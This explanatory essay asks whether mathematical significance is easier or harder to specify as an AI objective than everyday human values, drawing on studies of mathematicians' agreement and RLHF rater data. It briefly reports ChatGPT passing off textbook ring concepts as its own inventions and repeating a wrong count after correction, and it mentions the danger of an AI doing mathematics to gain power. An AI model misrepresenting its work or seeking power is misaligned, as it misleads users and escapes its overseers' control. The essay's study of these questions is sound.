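# Is mathematical value easier or harder to specify for an AI than everyday human values?

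## What is being specified, and what would make it easier

An AI system that learns by optimisation needs an objective, which is a formula, reward or written instruction that separates good output from bad. An objective is hard to write when it has to capture a human value, and researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, have long argued about how hard. Mathematicians care a great deal about whether a theorem is worth proving. No program can check that, even though mathematics looks like a small, tidy subject and a computer can check a proof line by line. Mathematicians' judgement of worth may be easier or harder to specify for an AI than ordinary judgements about help, harm, honesty and fairness.

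Mathematical truths are easy to generate. A program that starts from the axioms of set theory and applies the rules of inference in every possible order will print theorems forever, but most of them will be as trivial as "2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6". Gangloff (2026) argues in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that mathematics cannot simply be the record of everything true, because a machine could enumerate that. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) picture the theorems as a tree growing out of the axioms, in which the ones that interest people form a very thin branching path.

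### A sound definition that may matter to nobody

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* (cohenmacaulay, 2022) defines mathematics as the study of statements in a formal system that are "true and interesting". It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place, soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. cohenmacaulay, a specialist in commutative ring theory, asked ChatGPT for a new concept about rings. (A ring is a collection of things one can add, subtract and multiply, such as the whole numbers or the hours on a clock face.) ChatGPT first presented textbook notions as its own inventions. It produced something new only when the prompt asked for a "fictional" concept, although in pure mathematics any consistent fictional concept is also a real one.

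The resulting concept was renamed the *n*-cohesive ring. The characteristic of a ring is the smallest number of 1s that add up to 0, and its units are the elements that have a multiplicative inverse. A commutative ring is *n*-cohesive if, for every prime *p* that divides the characteristic, *p*ⁿ divides the number of units. Arithmetic modulo 32, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 32, has characteristic 32, so the only prime to check is 2. The units are the sixteen odd numbers from 1 to 31, and 16 = 2⁴, so the ring is 4-cohesive. Arithmetic modulo 7 has characteristic 7 and six units. Since 7 does not divide 6, this ring is not *n*-cohesive for any positive *n*.

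ChatGPT made errors in its examples. It gave the first ring 32 units, accepted the correction to 16, and kept claiming that 32 divides the number of units. The definition is still rigorous and has non-trivial examples, and cohenmacaulay knew of nothing equivalent in the literature. cohenmacaulay could imagine a mid-tier journal accepting a strong classification theorem about the idea, or a student working on it as a project, but a commenter thought it unlikely to be worth studying. A proof checker can't settle this disagreement, because definitions aren't true or false.

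The same post describes a larger thought experiment, in which people build an artificial mathematician, connect it to the world's most powerful supercomputer and ask for truth and beauty. Months later it delivers thousands of pages on "quasitowers". The arguments seem right, but they include no object or open problem that human mathematicians care about. Other machines then write papers about the objects in that treatise, and others write about those papers, so the whole literature grows further from human mathematics. The axioms don't prevent this, because they don't distinguish the Riemann hypothesis, for a century and a half the most famous problem about prime numbers, from a random well-formed string of symbols. Difficulty doesn't distinguish it either, since some random strings have far longer derivations.

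Human mathematicians can drift too. Woit (2022), in *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, quotes John von Neumann's 1947 warning that a field far from its empirical source may decay into a "disorganized mass of details and complexities". Von Neumann thought that neighbouring subjects with closer links to experience, or people of exceptional taste, could prevent this. A machine would need some substitute for these influences.

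AI has progressed much faster than the post expected on the proving half of "true and interesting". The post gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a decent journal would publish a correct proof written mainly by an AI. For 2026 alone, Gangloff lists an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude in eleven days. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that AI systems produced work on four of the seven Clay Millennium Prize Problems in about a month that autumn. But people had already posed all these questions. As Gangloff observes, the systems worked towards fixed objectives within a fairly fixed framework, and nobody had simply asked them for truth and beauty. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a passage from proof scarcity to proof abundance. This makes the choice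 among results more pressing, because correctness now rules out so little.

### The exchange of 2022 and the two claims

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist on machine learning, was unimpressed by the worry, replying under the post that aligning a mathematical AI is about as hard as aligning an image generator and has very little in common with the alignment problem proper. Gwern argued that if the AI proves something useless, developers can discard the result and run it again, losing only some electricity. If it produces elaborate theories with no apparent use, they can test whether access to its theorems shortens the proofs of theorems people already care about, or whether models trained on them prove things better. They can then keep training the AI, rewarding what helps and penalising tangents. Gwern acknowledged one danger, a system that does mathematics to make itself more powerful.

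Gwern's reply is one version of the *best-case claim*, which holds that mathematical value is the easiest to specify because mathematicians share its standards, the standards are internal to the subject, and mistakes do little harm. The standards are internal in that a judge can assess a lemma without first settling what makes a life go well or how to divide an inheritance. Gwern relied mostly on the point that mistakes do little harm.

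In *All of cohenmacaulay's Comments + Replies*, cohenmacaulay, who wrote the post, agrees that if the task is to finish a particular proof with existing tools, it makes sense to reward short proofs and penalise wandering. But this doesn't work for a project that may run for decades, because no one can check whether a new theory shortens a proof that doesn't exist yet. Much of the abstract algebra that Fermat's Last Theorem eventually required would have looked like a tangent for generations. Somebody has to decide early on whether to reward such an invention or penalise it as another useless abstraction like cohesive rings, without knowing which abstract work deserves the reward. Grant committees already have this trouble with human mathematicians. For a sufficiently technical paper, the only people able to judge its relevance may be twenty friends of its author.

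Gwern's waste basket depends on someone knowing what to put in it. A person can judge a picture at a glance but not a thousand pages of new theory, and few readers are competent to judge the theory at all. Gwern's partial answer was to train models on past mathematics to predict which work later proves useful. Whether that is possible has to be tested by experiment. The two did not really disagree about how much harm a bad theorem does.

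The *harder-target claim* is that mathematical worth is harder to specify than everyday values, because it is more abstract and people demonstrate it less. Almost anyone can recognise a broken promise, and most people have seen hundreds. Very few people ever show what makes a definition in ring theory a good one, and they do so after years of training, to a small audience. The claim goes further than cohenmacaulay's 2022 post, which did not make this comparison. In that post, cohenmacaulay said that getting ethics right matters far more, noted the habit of treating mathematics as the simplified setting, and doubted that anyone knew how to succeed even there.

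Much of the interest in the dispute comes from *transfer*, the inference from success or failure with mathematics to what would happen with human values in general. Failure with mathematics suggests that we would also fail with other values if mathematics is the easy case, but it is only weak evidence about them if mathematics is the hard case.

### Targets, objectives and proxies

A *specification target* is what a formula, reward or instruction is meant to capture. This comparison has two main targets. *Mathematical significance* is how valuable mathematicians judge a correct result, definition or question to be. *Everyday human values* are the preferences and moral judgements that people apply to help, harm, honesty, fairness and daily choices. *Correctness*, meaning whether a proof follows from the axioms, is a separate target, and a proof checker such as Lean decides it for formal proofs.

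*Outer alignment* is the match between the objective that developers train an AI on and what they want from it. A system can also fail by learning to pursue something other than its training objective, even if that objective is perfect. The difficulty with mathematical significance is in specifying the objective. Machine learning needs something to optimise, and Aggarwal and colleagues think it is unclear whether the qualities people value in mathematics can be expressed as an objective outside restricted cases.

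So developers use a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the target. Gangloff lists some that current systems rely on: the length of a proof divided by the length of its statement, how much a result compresses other results, and the judgment of a language model. The ratio favors short statements with long proofs, which are often deep, but it would also give very high scores to some results that hardly anyone would want. For example, a claim about the trillionth digit of pi takes one line to state and a huge calculation to prove.

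When nobody can write the formula, one can collect choices instead. *Comparative judgement* measures a quality by asking many people which of two items has more of it. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives item A a hidden score *a* and item B a hidden score *b*, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A at

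P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If two items have equal scores, the model predicts that judges will prefer each one 50% of the time. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring item's share to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. So if theorem A leads theorem B by a point and B leads C by a point, the model predicts that judges will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if no judge compared A with C. To fit the model, a computer looks for the scores that would have made the recorded choices most probable. Developers can also train a neural network to produce the scores, so that it can rate items no judge has seen.

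The formula makes assumptions that matter for both targets. It places every item on a single scale and uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score therefore changes nothing, and the scores don't show whether any of the items is worth having. If judges ranked all the papers in the imaginary quasitower literature against one another, the scores would not show that every paper was worthless. Pooled scores also fail to distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the judges always choose A and the other half always choose B, the two items get equal scores, just as they would if every judge tossed a coin.

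Gangloff uses the same S-shaped curve for a slightly different kind of choice, whether a group of mathematicians singles out a theorem at all. The natural measure of success is the *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a chosen item above an unchosen one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.78 means the score ranks the chosen theorem higher in 78 pairs out of 100.

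### Significance, interest, beauty, explanation

Studies of mathematical taste do not all measure the same quality, so a finding about one quality may not hold for another. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call a result *interesting* when working mathematicians learn something from it that bears on their goals and values. A result can fall short because it is trivial and teaches nobody anything, or because it concerns structures with no connection to the rest of mathematics, like the quasitowers. Gangloff uses a narrower standard for pure mathematics, under which an interesting result belongs in a minimal framework from which one could rebuild existing mathematics.

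Neither definition is directly measurable. Gangloff records whether people put a theorem at the centre of their discourse, by naming it, listing it as a main result or stating it in an introduction. This differs from how often later proofs use the theorem, since a lemma may be used often and never get a name.

*Explanatory value* belongs mainly to proofs. A proof has it when it shows why a statement is true as well as that it is true. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used an enormous computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians had sought a proof for over a century, but this one explained very little, and it caused a long controversy. The geometer William Thurston, whom Weatherall and Wolfson quote, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof and came from people's desire to understand it.

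*Beauty* is different again. Tao's partial list of seven goals of mathematics includes making enduring works of aesthetic value, along with solving problems, building theories, understanding the world and training the next generation. Von Neumann thought that aesthetic motives govern almost all of mathematics, and he warned about fields where only those motives remain.

Significance is the broadest of these notions, and mathematicians cite the other qualities among their reasons for calling work significant. A survey of beautiful proofs or a count of named theorems is therefore evidence about a proxy for significance, though possibly a good one. Tao points out that progress on the different goals of mathematics has historically gone together, so one could stand in for the rest. He expects heavy optimisation of one or two goals to make progress on the goals diverge.

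### Five tests

People may call a target "easy" because judges agree on it, its rules fit on a few pages, examples are plentiful, clever prose can't fool its checker, or errors show at once. The correctness of a formal proof has all five advantages. Users disagree about which pictures are good, and nobody can write down what makes one good, but developers of image generators get by because they have vast numbers of examples and users can reject a bad picture in a second. Gwern's comparison is therefore a claim about particular advantages, which mathematical significance may not share.

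Agreement among judges means that the people whose opinion counts independently reach the same verdict. Where they do not, there is no single target to specify until somebody decides whose verdict prevails. The LessWrong poster and one commenter judged *n*-cohesive rings differently, which is only an anecdote but is some evidence against assuming that mathematicians share standards.

A target might also be expressible as a short rule that a programmer could write down and a machine could apply. Tao tries to write such a rule for problem solving alone. "Solve as many unsolved problems as possible" invites wrong proofs, so Tao adds that solutions must be verified, then clearly communicated, then accepted by the community, and finally given a place in the definitive theory of the field. The final rule contains terms that only a community of mathematicians can apply. Everyday values may be no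 easier to state, since according to the complexity of value argument, no short rule captures them.

Good examples can make up for a missing rule if they are numerous and clear, include failures, and cover the kinds of cases the system will face. The last condition is hard to meet in research mathematics, because a machine that invents new concepts is by design working on cases no one has judged yet. The task is then *value extrapolation*, which means extending values beyond the cases people have judged, to what they would endorse with more knowledge and reflection. Examples also go out of date because, as Aggarwal and colleagues stress, mathematical interest depends partly on which parts of the subject people have already explored.

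Robustness under optimisation is harder to achieve than a good fit to the examples. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. A score that ranks existing theorems well has mostly been tested on theorems that someone thought worth writing down. An optimiser also searches everything else and will find whatever the score overrates, which could include facts as trivial as the trillionth digit of pi.

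The remaining advantage is that mistakes can be corrected early and with little loss. Gwern was surely right that little is lost when an AI proves a dull theorem, but the correction may not come early. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Peter Shor could think of almost no sure sign that a line of research had been worthwhile, except that it turns out to connect with other areas of mathematics. He had in mind established theorems that prove to be exactly the tool another field needs. A trainer who waits for that sign may wait for decades, while the AI goes on producing papers.

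## Whose judgement counts, and how far the judges agree

The best-case claim assumes that mathematicians share their standards. If they don't, anyone who wants to specify mathematical significance must first decide which mathematicians to listen to. Researchers have tested this assumption for beauty and explanatory value, two of the qualities mathematicians cite when they call work significant. The results seem to conflict, largely because the researchers asked in different ways.

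### Twenty equations

*Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) used comparative judgement with 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each person saw 20 random pairs from a set of 20 equations and clicked on the more beautiful equation in each pair, going by instinct when unsure. The researchers then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to each group's choices.

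All three groups put Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, at the top. Both groups of mathematicians put the second Bianchi identity, a formula about curvature, at the bottom. Among the British mathematicians Euler's identity scored 2.391, and the runner-up was Stokes's theorem, which relates an integral over a region to an integral over its boundary, with 1.147. The gap is 1.244, so the model predicts that a British mathematician will prefer Euler's identity with probability

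1 / (1 + exp(−1.244)) = 0.776,

or about 78% of the time. Against the Bianchi identity, with its score of −1.461, the figure is 98%.

To measure agreement, Sa and colleagues drew two random groups of 12 people from the same population, scored the equations separately from each group's choices, and correlated the two sets of scores. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. An average near 1 would mean that the two groups nearly always produce the same scale, and one near 0 that their scales are unrelated. The averages were 0.721 for the British mathematicians, 0.722 for the Chinese mathematicians and 0.701 for the undergraduates. The correlation was 0.846 between the full groups of British and Chinese mathematicians, and 0.781 between the British mathematicians and the undergraduates.

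These are high figures for a matter of taste, but they describe averages over groups. Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each judge, so a group can be consistent even when its members are not. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, connects the two levels. If one judge's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* judges has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

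With *k* = 12 and *R* = 0.721, solving for *r* gives 0.721 / (12 − 11 × 0.721), or about 0.18. So equation scores based on one British mathematician's 20 comparisons would correlate only weakly with scores based on another's 20.

Some of that weakness comes from thin data. Twenty equations make 190 pairs, and each judge saw only about 20 of them. Mathematicians' ratings also change over time. Sa and colleagues took their equations from a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and others, in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations and then rated them again two or three weeks later. The two rounds correlated at 0.612. A low figure for one judge therefore reflects a mixture of personal taste, passing mood and too few questions, which these studies can't separate. Even so, a developer may be able to depend on a panel's verdict without being able to depend on that of any one member, however eminent.

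The same formula puts the reliability of scores from all 24 mathematicians in each country at about 0.84. Even if British and Chinese mathematicians had exactly the same taste, two sets of scores that reliable would correlate at about 0.84. The observed correlation was 0.846, so the study gives no sign of an overall national difference. With only 20 equations, it could have missed a moderate one, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.645 to 0.937. The rankings of some equations did differ a good deal. For example, the British mathematicians ranked the fact that eˣ is its own derivative fifth, and the Chinese mathematicians ranked it sixteenth.

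It is less clear what the groups were agreeing about. Shorter equations scored higher, and ten extra characters lowered the predicted score among British mathematicians by 0.89, almost a quarter of the range. Several of the equations are also famous, and people tend to like what they have seen often. Sa and colleagues did not ask which equations the judges already knew, so they could not test whether familiarity explains the result.

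### One proof from the Book

Erdős used to speak of a Book in which God keeps the perfect proofs. Martin Aigner and Günter Ziegler later published a collection of candidates and called one of them "simply the best". It proves that if finitely many points in a plane do not all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. Pair each line through at least two of the points with each point off that line, and pick the pair with the smallest distance between line and point. Suppose the chosen line contained at least three of the points, and draw a perpendicular to it from the chosen point. Two of the points on the line would lie on the same side of the perpendicular's foot, counting a point at the foot as on either side. The line joining the chosen point to whichever of these two is farther from the foot would then pass closer to the other one, which contradicts the choice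 of the smallest distance.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, showed this proof to 112 mathematicians, 47 of them doctoral students, and asked how accurately each of twenty adjectives described it. Four of the adjectives (ingenious, inspired, profound and striking) made up an aesthetic score from 4 to 20, on which 60.4% of the mathematicians put the proof below the midpoint and 31.5% put it above. A cluster analysis suggested three groups. The largest group, of 51, found the proof attractive, precise, useful and simple. Another 25 found it useful but rated it low on everything else, and the remaining 36 rated it low on everything, especially aesthetics. Neither career stage nor a background in pure or applied mathematics predicted the mathematicians' views of the proof, and Inglis and Aberdein admitted that they had no good hypothesis about what did.

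Sa and colleagues think the method explains most of the conflict with their own results. People are better at telling which of two rooms is hotter than at estimating the temperature of one, and mathematicians may differ on how good a proof must be to count as "striking". They also asked 31 British mathematicians to compare eight proofs, five of them from Aigner and Ziegler's collection, to check that the agreement was not limited to equations. Reliability was 0.643, a little lower than for equations but well above zero. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked first.

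Both findings can be true, because two mathematicians might rank eight proofs identically while one finds all eight striking and the other only two. The ranking is enough for some purposes, such as when an AI has to choose between two proofs of the same lemma. But an AI that must decide whether a long new theory deserves another month of computing needs a threshold for worthwhile work, which comparative judgement omits by design. The 112 mathematicians disagreed about this kind of threshold, but they judged only one proof and might have agreed about another.

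Reputation affects the ratings too. *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?* (Inglis and Aberdein, 2020) reports a later experiment in which mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tended to conform to those of others. According to Sa and colleagues' summary, 203 mathematicians rated the same proof, and half were told that it came from Aigner and Ziegler's book. Knowing the source raised the ratings of pure mathematicians but not those of applied mathematicians, probably because The Book is better known in pure mathematics, where Erdős did most of his work. Such conformity raises the measured agreement without making mathematical value any easier to specify. It also gives no guidance about a theorem that an AI has just produced, because nobody has praised it yet.

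### Which proof explains best

In this literature, judges agree most about how well an argument explains a result. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues used nine arguments for one elementary proposition, that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2 then x is 1 or 4. The arguments include a one-line factorisation, a proof by contradiction, the deformation of a cube into a box, and a numerical computer search for the roots. Sixteen mathematicians at the University of Auckland and 22 at Rutgers University each made 20 comparisons, choosing the argument that best explained why the proposition holds.

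When the mathematicians were split into random groups of eight, reliability was 0.882 at Auckland and 0.910 at Rutgers. The scores from the two universities correlated at 0.909. The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to make these results comparable with those for equations.

| Study | Judges | Group size | Reliability of the group | Implied reliability of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sa and colleagues, beauty of equations | British mathematicians | 12 | 0.721 | 0.18 |
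| | Chinese mathematicians | 12 | 0.722 | 0.18 |
| | British undergraduates | 12 | 0.701 | 0.16 |
| Mejía Ramos and colleagues, explanatory value of proofs | Auckland mathematicians | 8 | 0.882 | 0.48 |
| | Rutgers mathematicians | 8 | 0.910 | 0.56 |

By the same formula, four to six mathematicians judging beauty would be needed to match the reliability of one judging explanation, but this comparison overstates the advantage of explanation. The explanation study had nine items instead of twenty, so each item came up more than four times per judge instead of twice. Two of the nine were also easy to rank low. The cube picture and the numerical search, both doubtful as proofs, scored −1.97 and −2.70, while the other seven arguments scored between −0.25 and 1.52. Judges who agree only that a numerical search explains nothing will already produce a high correlation.

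The "elementary" proof and the "two-column" proof in the set use the same algebra, but the two-column version spells out more of the steps. The elementary version scored 1.52 and the other −0.18, which implies that mathematicians would prefer the elementary version about 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues had told the judges to ignore how a particular audience might receive the argument, but the judges apparently couldn't, or wouldn't, separate the reason a theorem is true from how easily a reader like themselves could take it in. If so, agreement should fall as proofs become more specialised, because readers will differ more in what they already know. Mejía Ramos and colleagues say that a theory of explanation along these lines would predict this, and they leave it for others to test. The most encouraging number in the table comes from the material least like research mathematics,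 which is almost entirely specialised.

### What mathematics is for

Judges who agree about equations can still disagree about why anyone should do mathematics. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop in Leiden in September 2025. Some participants were glad that computers might free them from tedious parts of proof writing, while others thought those parts might hold something essential to the craft. Commelin and colleagues attribute this disagreement to a "genuine diversity of views about basic values" and warn against simple generalisations about what mathematicians want.

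The Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI, grew out of the same workshop. The group that wrote it reached a consensus on the main points, according to Leiden University (2026), but it took months. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes one member, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, saying that the process "tested everyone's patience". The secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, which endorsed the text, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. So mathematicians can agree on a text when they have time to negotiate, but the comparison studies measured independent agreement.

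A sharper dispute followed in September 2026. Tao's post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) carries a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, the declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The signatories hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to serve as landmarks because anyone who solved one almost certainly had new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories argue that if AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, solving problems may hinder understanding.

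The declaration also describes the mathematical community as "a miniature version of humanity", whose members take very different approaches but share core values. This is close to the premise of the best-case claim. More than 7,200 people signed the declaration within five days, but another Fields medallist would not rank the declaration's core value first.

Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the declaration. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 and failing, but learning a good deal about sequences of differences, which is the kind of benefit the signatories fear losing. But he could not accept the declaration's account of the goal, as he explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). Gowers sees a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems mainly in order to understand and those who seek understanding mainly in order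 to solve problems. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

Gowers had drawn the contrast 25 years earlier in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. The geometer Michael Atiyah said that he had never started with any goal except understanding mathematics. Erdős left behind an enormous number of problems and solutions but much less theory. Gowers observed that theory-building subjects were then more fashionable, and that people in them often saw their own work as the core of mathematics and saw combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, as peripheral.

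His defence of combinatorics includes a result whose worth isn't apparent from its statement. Take *N* points, join every pair with a line, and colour each line red or blue. Erdős wanted to show that *N* can be quite large before some *k* points must have all their connecting lines in one colour. To prove this, Erdős coloured the lines at random. The lines connecting a given set of *k* points are then all the same colour with probability 2^(1 − k(k−1)/2), and multiplying by the number of sets of *k* points gives the expected number of one-coloured sets. For *N* = 32 and *k* = 10 there are about 64.5 million sets, each with a chance of one in 2⁴⁴, so the expected number is about 0.000004. Because this average is below 1, at least one colouring has no one-coloured set, and the proof doesn't require finding that colouring.

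According to Gowers, this result is famous because combinatorialists learned from it to look for good examples by choosing at random, which made many apparently impossible problems almost trivial. Its fame does not come from its difficulty or its applications, and it did not settle an old problem. Gowers thinks that general principles like this one organise combinatorics in the way that deep theorems organise more theoretical subjects. A judge who looks for deep theorems may therefore see only isolated results.

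Pooling the two cultures' judgements hides their disagreement, because a divided panel can produce the same scores as one whose judges all have a slight preference. If 60 judges out of 100 always prefer a new theory and the other 40 always prefer the solution of a hard problem, the Bradley–Terry model gives the theory a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41. Adding enough combinatorialists to the panel would put the solution ahead.

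For most of the history of mathematics, the disagreement between problem-solvers and theory-builders had few consequences. Solving a great problem usually required understanding something new, so both could admire the same work for different reasons. But a proof that a machine finds and nobody understands gives problem-solvers most of what they wanted and theory-builders very little. The comparison studies could not have detected this disagreement, because they used equations and proofs that people had long understood.

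Even people who agree that understanding is the goal may disagree about what counts as understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has kept changing. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbols, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not digested. On this view, a specification that fixed today's idea of understanding would soon be out of date. Nguyen's examples show that standards change, but not that any standard is acceptable, and the signatories could reply that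 in each case people still wanted somebody to follow the argument.

M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response, agrees that mathematics is about understanding and asks why the profession doesn't act like it. Departments count papers and citations, and postdocs depend on their publication lists. This makes it harder to write an objective for an AI, because what mathematicians reward differs from what they say they value. An AI trained on hiring decisions would learn to value different things from one trained on the declaration.

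Grant Sanderson, who makes widely watched films about mathematics, asks what should replace proofs if they no longer indicate understanding. In *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest of it* (2026), he proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit once reserved for proofs of open problems. The results of Mejía Ramos and colleagues offer some hope that judges could award such credit consistently, at least where the mathematics is as simple as a cubic equation.

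### Raters of AI answers

Chatbot developers collect comparison data on everyday values by showing people two or more answers to the same request and asking which is better. The choice usually depends on a mix of helpfulness, honesty and harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a separate set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, agreed on 77.3%. Bai and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

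The contractors' 72.6% and the British mathematicians' 0.721 are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. The contractors' figure is how often two individuals make the same choice, and chance would give 50%. The mathematicians' figure is a correlation between the average scores of two groups of twelve, and chance would give 0.

The scores can be roughly converted into rates of agreement. If each judge independently prefers A to B with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For Euler's identity against Stokes's theorem, *p* is 0.776, so two British mathematicians should agree about 65% of the time. The average over all 190 pairs of equations, using the British scores, is about 63%. The true figure is probably a little lower, because noise in a small sample spreads the fitted scores too far apart. On this measure, two mathematicians agree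 about the beauty of equations no more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about chatbot answers, and less often than OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other.

This counts against the idea that mathematicians are unusually unanimous, but it doesn't establish that everyday values are clearer. Agreement depends heavily on how different the items are. Many pairs of chatbot answers contain one that is plainly wrong or ignores the request, whereas all 20 equations were respectable mathematics. The contractors also had detailed written instructions, while the mathematicians had only the word "beautiful". A fair test would use items that differ by similar amounts in both tasks, give both groups the same amount of guidance, and have the same number of judges make the same number of comparisons.

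Data from different cultures are even harder to compare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the largest study of moral choices, used an online game to collect about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. People in most places preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian countries. The broad order of priorities is therefore widely shared, as it is for equations, but the weights differ. However, the game deliberately sets one value against another, while the British and Chinese mathematicians were not asked to sacrifice one equation for another.

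Findings about cultural differences also depend on how researchers obtain them. Sa and colleagues review a related dispute about philosophical intuitions, such as those about when a person knows something. Early studies reported differences between Westerners and East Asians, but one had only 24 Asian participants and another questioned its Asian participants in English. A later study questioned 521 people from four cultural backgrounds in their own languages and found similar patterns in all four groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery have since objected that many other reported differences do replicate. The evidence is too unsettled for a single figure to represent how far people agree about either mathematical value or everyday human values.

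### Clear value or selected judges?

Mathematicians may agree because mathematical worth is plain to anyone who looks carefully. They may also agree because of who becomes a mathematician. Students spend years learning which results their teachers admire, and those who find these results dull tend to leave the field, so a survey of professional mathematicians reaches only the people who stayed.

The evidence fits some mixture of the two. The undergraduates in the study by Sa and colleagues had nearly the same taste as the professionals, which suggests that this taste doesn't take decades to acquire. But they had already chosen mathematics and attended lectures on it. Sa and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gregor Hayn-Leichsenring and others, who asked 20 mathematics undergraduates and 20 undergraduates with no university mathematics to sort 64 equations by beauty. The mathematics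 students agreed with one another more than the other students did, and only they showed a clear preference for equations with fewer symbols. Both groups gave higher ratings to equations they knew. This suggests that agreement grows with mathematical education, but it can't show whether the education changes people's taste or attracts people who already have it. To find out, someone would have to follow the same students from school onwards, including those who leave mathematics. Mejía Ramos and colleagues likewise leave open whether judgements of explanation come from absorbing the norms of the profession.

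Selection can also affect ratings of everyday values. OpenAI screened its main group of contractors partly by how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers. The separate group skipped the screening and agreed with each other slightly more, so the screening evidently didn't produce the agreement. But both groups were small, came through the same hiring channels and worked for the same client, so they are a poor sample of chatbot users.

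If a developer only wants an AI to please mathematicians, it hardly matters why mathematicians agree, because a shared taste is a usable target even if their training created it. The reason matters a great deal when comparing mathematical value with everyday values. Mathematical value may look easier to specify simply because its judges are a smaller group that has already lost its dissenters, which can't happen to humanity as a whole. Twenty-four people from one religious order, or one hospital's ethics committee, might also agree strongly about right and wrong.

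Defenders of the best-case claim can accept this and argue that it helps their case. Few people feel wronged because nobody consulted them about *n*-cohesive rings, but someone who has to live with an AI's idea of fairness has a legitimate complaint if its developers left out everyone who disagreed. A developer can therefore restrict the judges of mathematics to experts without much controversy, whereas doing the same in ethics would itself be a moral decision that many would reject. This seems to be a real advantage for mathematics, though a limited one, because physicists, engineers and the public who pay for research also have an interest in which mathematics gets done. Commelin and colleagues also worry that commercial interest in AI could redirect the field's priorities from outside.

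The advantage also depends on there being experts to ask. If an AI invents a new branch of algebra, nobody is yet an expert in it, and the first people qualified to judge it will be those who thought it worth several years of study. By contrast, a family that gets careless advice from an AI about an inheritance can object the same day.

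## Writing the target down as a rule

A developer could do without judges if a short rule captured mathematical significance. Mathematicians and programmers have proposed many rules that mention only statements, proofs and the links between them, but each gives a high score to something dull. Those ingredients should be enough if the standards of mathematics are internal, as they are under the best-case claim.

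### Hardy's criteria and the early programs

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy called a theorem serious if it connects significant ideas. A significant idea has generality, which means that many theorems of different kinds use it, and depth, which is roughly how much other mathematics lies beneath it. Hardy also wanted the best theorems to be unexpected, inevitable and economical. As an example of a fact that fails these tests, he noted that 153, 370, 371 and 407 are the only numbers after 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits (153 = 1 + 125 + 27). He thought this fact suited puzzle columns because neither its statement nor its proof leads to any significant generalisation.

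Hardy's criteria can't go into a program as they stand, because he explains seriousness by significance, which is what the rule is supposed to define. A program could measure generality by counting the theorems that use an idea, but the trivial fact that everything equals itself would then rank near the top.

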